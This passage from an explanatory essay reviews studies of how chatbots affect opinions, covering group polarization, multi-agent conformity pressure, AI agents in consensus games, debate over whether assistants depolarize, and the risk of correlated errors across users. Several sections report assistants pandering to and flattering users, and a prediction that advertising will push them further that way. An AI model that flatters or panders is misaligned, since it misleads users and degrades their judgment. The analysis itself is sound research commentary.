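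| Information cascade | A view of other people's choices without their evidence | No view of other users' choices |
| Echo chamber | A choice of like-minded sources, often with a shared identity | One source, which may adapt to the user |

Group polarization shows how a finding about groups can apply in part to one person and one assistant. Tom rates his opposition to a planned cycle lane at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and his three neighbours average 8. At a meeting he hears three arguments against the lane that are new to him and one in favour. If each argument moves him half a point in its direction, he ends up at 7. He then notices that he is still the mildest opponent in the room and moves halfway to his neighbours' average, to 7.5.

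An assistant that gave Tom the same four arguments in private would also move him to 7, but no further. If it gave him two new arguments on each side, he would stay at 6. The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues is consistent with this, since agreeing and disagreeing chatbots differed in how extreme they left people's views only when they supplied facts. An assistant can bring back some social comparison by telling Tom that most residents feel as he does, but nobody seems to have tested whether hearing this from a chatbot affects people the way a room full of neighbours does.

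Unshared information is a harder case. In a private chat, there are no colleagues to drown out an unshared fact by repeating what everybody knows, and the assistant can add facts that the user has never heard. But it can't know that Paul paid for the room unless Nora says so. If there is a 30 per cent chance that she mentions it, that is also the chance that it comes up. If Paul were there too and no more likely than Nora to mention it, the chance would be 51 per cent. He would surely be more likely to mention it, since he has the best reason to.

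Replacing the assistant with a friend wouldn't necessarily bring in a dissenting voice, as Maier and colleagues' human advisers seldom challenged anyone's plan.

### Several agents against one

Conformity is easier to test with AI than the other findings, because researchers can add speakers without adding arguments. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025), 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. The chatbots agreed with each participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. They ran on GPT-4, now a very old model, but their arguments came from a script. Everyone read the same arguments in the same order, and only the number of apparent speakers differed.

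On a six-point scale, people who faced three chatbots that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the chatbots' view, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five chatbots did not shift opinions reliably more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest that unanimous opposition from five felt like coercion and made people resist. With about 30 people per group, chance could also explain why five did no better than three.

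People's opinions became more extreme by 0.58 points when five chatbots agreed with them, 0.13 when three did and 0.25 when one did. Only the difference between five and three was significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that agreement from several chatbots makes people more extreme than agreement from one.

The clearest result is that people felt more pressure with five chatbots than with one. On a seven-point scale of normative influence, which covers feelings such as having to agree, people with five chatbots averaged 3.8 and 3.7 on the two topics, compared with 3.1 and 2.9 for people with one. One participant likened the five to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". The chat's host, also a chatbot, may have added to the pressure by pointing out that the others all agreed. Age may also account for some of the difference, because the group with five chatbots was about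 seven years younger on average than the others, and younger people in that group reported more pressure.

Informational influence did not differ significantly between the groups, but a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. Song and colleagues think people saw the chatbots' agreement as repetition, which would be sensible, because five chatbots that run on one model aren't five independent sources.

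People don't always conform to machines as they did to the group in Asch's experiment. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) cites three recreations of the experiment with robots. People did not conform significantly in one but did in another, and in the third, children conformed while adults tended to resist.

Their own experiment placed a companion beside the user instead of a majority against them. In Japan, 480 people chatted with a persuader that ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model, and urged them to eat better. Three of the four groups had a second chatbot in the conversation, which began by raising doubts. In two of these groups it gave in during the third of five turns, and in the other it never did. Some people also made small talk with it beforehand. The researchers report the differences between groups, from which one can work out how each companion changed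 people's attitudes compared with having none:

| Companion | Difference in attitude change, five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Gave in, after small talk | +0.27 (not significant) |
| Gave in, no small talk | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Never gave in, after small talk | −0.36 (significant) |

The title overstates what these figures show. People changed more with a companion that gave in than with one that held out, but not reliably more than people who faced the persuader alone. There is stronger evidence that a doubting companion made people harder to persuade, much as one ally helped Asch's students resist the majority.

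Participants' acceptance did jump in the turn when the companion gave in, but they rated each of their own messages after the conversation, when they already knew how it had gone. An ordinary chat has no companion of either kind, though a user could ask a second assistant to look for weaknesses in the first one's advice.

### An AI among other people

Assistants also take part in conversations among several people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied groups of 24 who had to find a common way to describe an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, members met in random pairs, described the shape in writing, and then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. Between none and three quarters of the members were AI agents. The consensus score is the average similarity of the final descriptions, and would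 be 1 if all were identical:

| Share of AI agents | Consensus score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

With only a few agents, the group settled on human descriptions, such as a sitting rabbit, while with many it settled on lists of triangles and squares. In between, neither side adapted enough to the other. When agents made up at least a third of the group, the humans moved further towards the agents' way of speaking than the agents did towards theirs. People were less willing to copy a partner they took for an AI, except in the group that was three quarters AI, where they were more willing. Yet agreement with the final description was lower in that group than in the group with few agents.

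The pattern is striking but rests on little data. Judging by the reported numbers of participants, there seems to have been one group for each mix, so a single odd group could look like a new regime. The group with the most agents had only six humans. The agents ran on a mid-sized model that is now old, and with a smaller version the group that was one third AI reached a score of 0.73 instead of 0.53. The game also scored everyone on matching at the end of each round, which gave them a reason to converge that someone asking an assistant about a tax bill doesn't have.

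Even before any interaction, the agents' descriptions were much more similar to one another than the humans' were, an observation that applies beyond the game. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents' shared training. That similarity gave the agents a common position from which to influence the group.

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) studied people and chatbots together in a setting closer to social media. In late 2024, 1,265 people rated political statements on a five-point scale and gave their reasons. One group then saw answers from three other people, while the other saw answers from two people and a message from a chatbot running on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. The chatbot had information on whether the statement was true and tailored its argument to the reader's likely news sources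 and style of reasoning. Everyone could then revise their rating and choose whom to follow.

People with the chatbot moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 for those without it. (A table in the paper reverses these two labels, but the text and charts agree.) The comparison shows that a well-informed message helped more than a third stranger's opinion. It doesn't show that people were conforming, and a chatbot given false answers might have misled them just as effectively.

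Proma and colleagues also report that participants with the chatbot later followed more accurate people, whose average error was 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.02 in the other group. But the calculation favours the chatbot group. To make the groups comparable, the researchers left out each participant's most accurate source, which was the chatbot for those who followed it and a person for everyone else. Suppose the available people have errors of 1, 2 and 3. For participants who follow all three, leaving out the best gives an average of 2.5. For participants who follow the chatbot and two of these people picked at random, leaving out the chatbot gives an average of 2, even though they chose no better. This could explain at least part of the reported difference.

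### Do chatbots reverse the effect of social media?

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, 28 March 2026), John Burn-Murdoch argued that assistants might undo the damage many people attribute to social media. He used tens of thousands of survey answers on policy and society to test which way popular chatbots steer conversations on those topics. All of them steered people away from the most extreme positions, Grok towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. On average, this held even when the chatbot knew the user's political leanings. The chatbots almost never endorsed conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines, which are over-represented among people who post on social media.

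The linguistics blog post *AI ↔ Social Media?* (Language Log, 2026) says the data come from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey, and cites reports of "AI psychosis" as evidence in the other direction. The online magazine UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science.

The finding seems to conflict with *AI Pandering*, in which chatbots moved towards the user's viewpoint in most conversations, but both can be true. *AI Pandering* measured movement from the chatbot's starting point, while Burn-Murdoch compared its replies with the user's position. Suppose a chatbot's usual position on an issue is 5 out of 10, and it shifts to 6 for a user at 9. It has pandered by one point but is still three points more moderate than the user.

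A moderate reply also doesn't necessarily make the reader more moderate. The user at 9 might take the 6 as partial agreement and stay at 9. In the closest test, by Rathje and colleagues, discussing gun control with default GPT-4o did not make people's opinions significantly more extreme, nor, as far as the published summaries show, did it make them more moderate.

Brady and Finkel, two professors at Northwestern University, replied on 12 June 2026 in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. They don't dispute that chatbots can make people's views more moderate, but they argue that the encouraging results come from chatbots designed to challenge users, and that companies have little reason to sell such a product once advertising pays for it. Facebook began ranking posts by popularity in 2009 to hold people's attention, and Brady and Finkel describe polarization as an unintended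 by-product. OpenAI started showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and within six weeks they were bringing in money at a rate of more than $100 million a year. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence the answers. Brady and Finkel consider this irrelevant because a company that earns money from time spent in the app will gradually favour whatever keeps people there, including flattery.

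Their description of the evidence is too narrow. Conlon and Schwardmann's default assistant flattered people but also moderated their choices, although nobody had designed it to challenge them. It's also uncertain whether more flattery would hold users' attention, since people in that experiment and in Naveed and Fain's didn't prefer the more sycophantic versions. But they gave their ratings after one session, and a company can measure which users keep coming back for months.

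The parallel with Facebook is also incomplete. Brady and Finkel describe how people learn to post more outrage because other users reward it with likes. A private chat has no such audience, so any reward would have to come from the assistant. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reasonably argue that AI researchers can learn much from the study of social media, although the problems aren't identical.

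The two sides are mostly talking about different times. Burn-Murdoch describes chatbots as they were in March 2026, and Brady and Finkel predict how advertising will change them. Researchers could test the prediction by sending the same political questions every month to the free version of an assistant, which carries advertisements, and to a paid version without them. If only the free version comes to agree with users more, the business model would be a likely cause, provided both versions run on the same underlying model.

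### When many people ask similar assistants

A population's collective judgment can get worse even if every conversation makes its user more moderate and more accurate. Crowds often judge well because their members' mistakes point in different directions and cancel out. If everyone consults the same assistant, its mistakes enter everyone's answers and don't cancel out.

Suppose 100 people estimate how many visitors a festival will attract. Alone, each has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10,000 visitors, and their errors are independent. An assistant has a typical error of 6,000, and each person's final estimate is halfway between their own guess and its answer.

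| | Typical error of one person | Typical error of the average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10 | 1.0 |
| All ask the same assistant | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| Each asks a different assistant with independent errors | 5.8 | 0.6 |

Every individual gains from the shared assistant, but the average of the crowd becomes three times less accurate. The formula for the average shows why:

error variance of the average = shared error variance + individual error variance / number of people

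Here that is 9 + 25/100. Adding people shrinks only the last term, so a million users would still be off by about 3. Something similar happens in an information cascade, where thousands of people add no information because they all follow the same two guesses. People in a cascade see what others chose, but users of one assistant can make the same mistake without knowing that the others exist.

Whether this matters depends on how the answers are used. Someone who wants her own tax bill to be right is better off with the smaller individual error. But elections, markets and expert panels combine many people's judgements, and there the loss could exceed the gain.

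Real assistants differ, but their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, all of them old by now. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. A user who hears the same answer from three assistants has therefore learned less than she may think. Political slants may overlap less, since Grok leaned one way in the Financial Times analysis and its competitors the other. However, ChatGPT is so widely used that many people are talking to the same assistant.

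Personalization doesn't necessarily help. Proma and colleagues gave every participant a message in a different style, but the verdict on each statement was the same, so a wrong verdict would have misled everyone. An assistant that also adapted its verdict would make users' errors less alike, but only by repeating part of what each user already believed. If it always agreed with the user, the group's views would stay as diverse as before, but nobody would be better informed.

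Conlon and Schwardmann's default assistant made individual answers more accurate, but as the festival example shows, the crowd's average could still have become less accurate. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to compare the error of the average answer with and without the assistant.

### Which mechanisms carry over

The effect of one-sided arguments is the group finding most likely to apply to one person and one assistant, because it needs only a reader and a biased selection of arguments, and experiments with chatbots have produced it. The pressure to avoid standing out needs a group. Several agents in one chat can create some of that pressure, but a user talking to a single assistant has no group to face afterwards. Even without a majority, a single assistant can influence people. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, an assistant's approval influenced people about as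 much as a person's, and Glickman and Sharot's participants picked up more bias from an AI than from other people.

Researchers haven't tested whether people count agreeing assistants as independent witnesses. They could show participants the same answer from five agents, tell half the participants that all five run on one model, and see whether the other half become more confident in it. To study unshared information, they could give the user and the assistant different halves of Stasser and Titus's facts and record which ones each mentions. Existing studies don't show whether an assistant would ask for the facts it lacks.

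Findings about echo chambers apply least directly to assistants. A feed surrounds people with sources they chose, while an assistant is one source that may shift towards the user's views, so the weak results from Facebook are not evidence for or against a similar effect in assistants. Cascades need a public record of other people's choices, which a private chat lacks. A cascade could still form if people publish what an assistant told them and developers train the next model on it, because later users would then get the same answer as though others had reached it independently.
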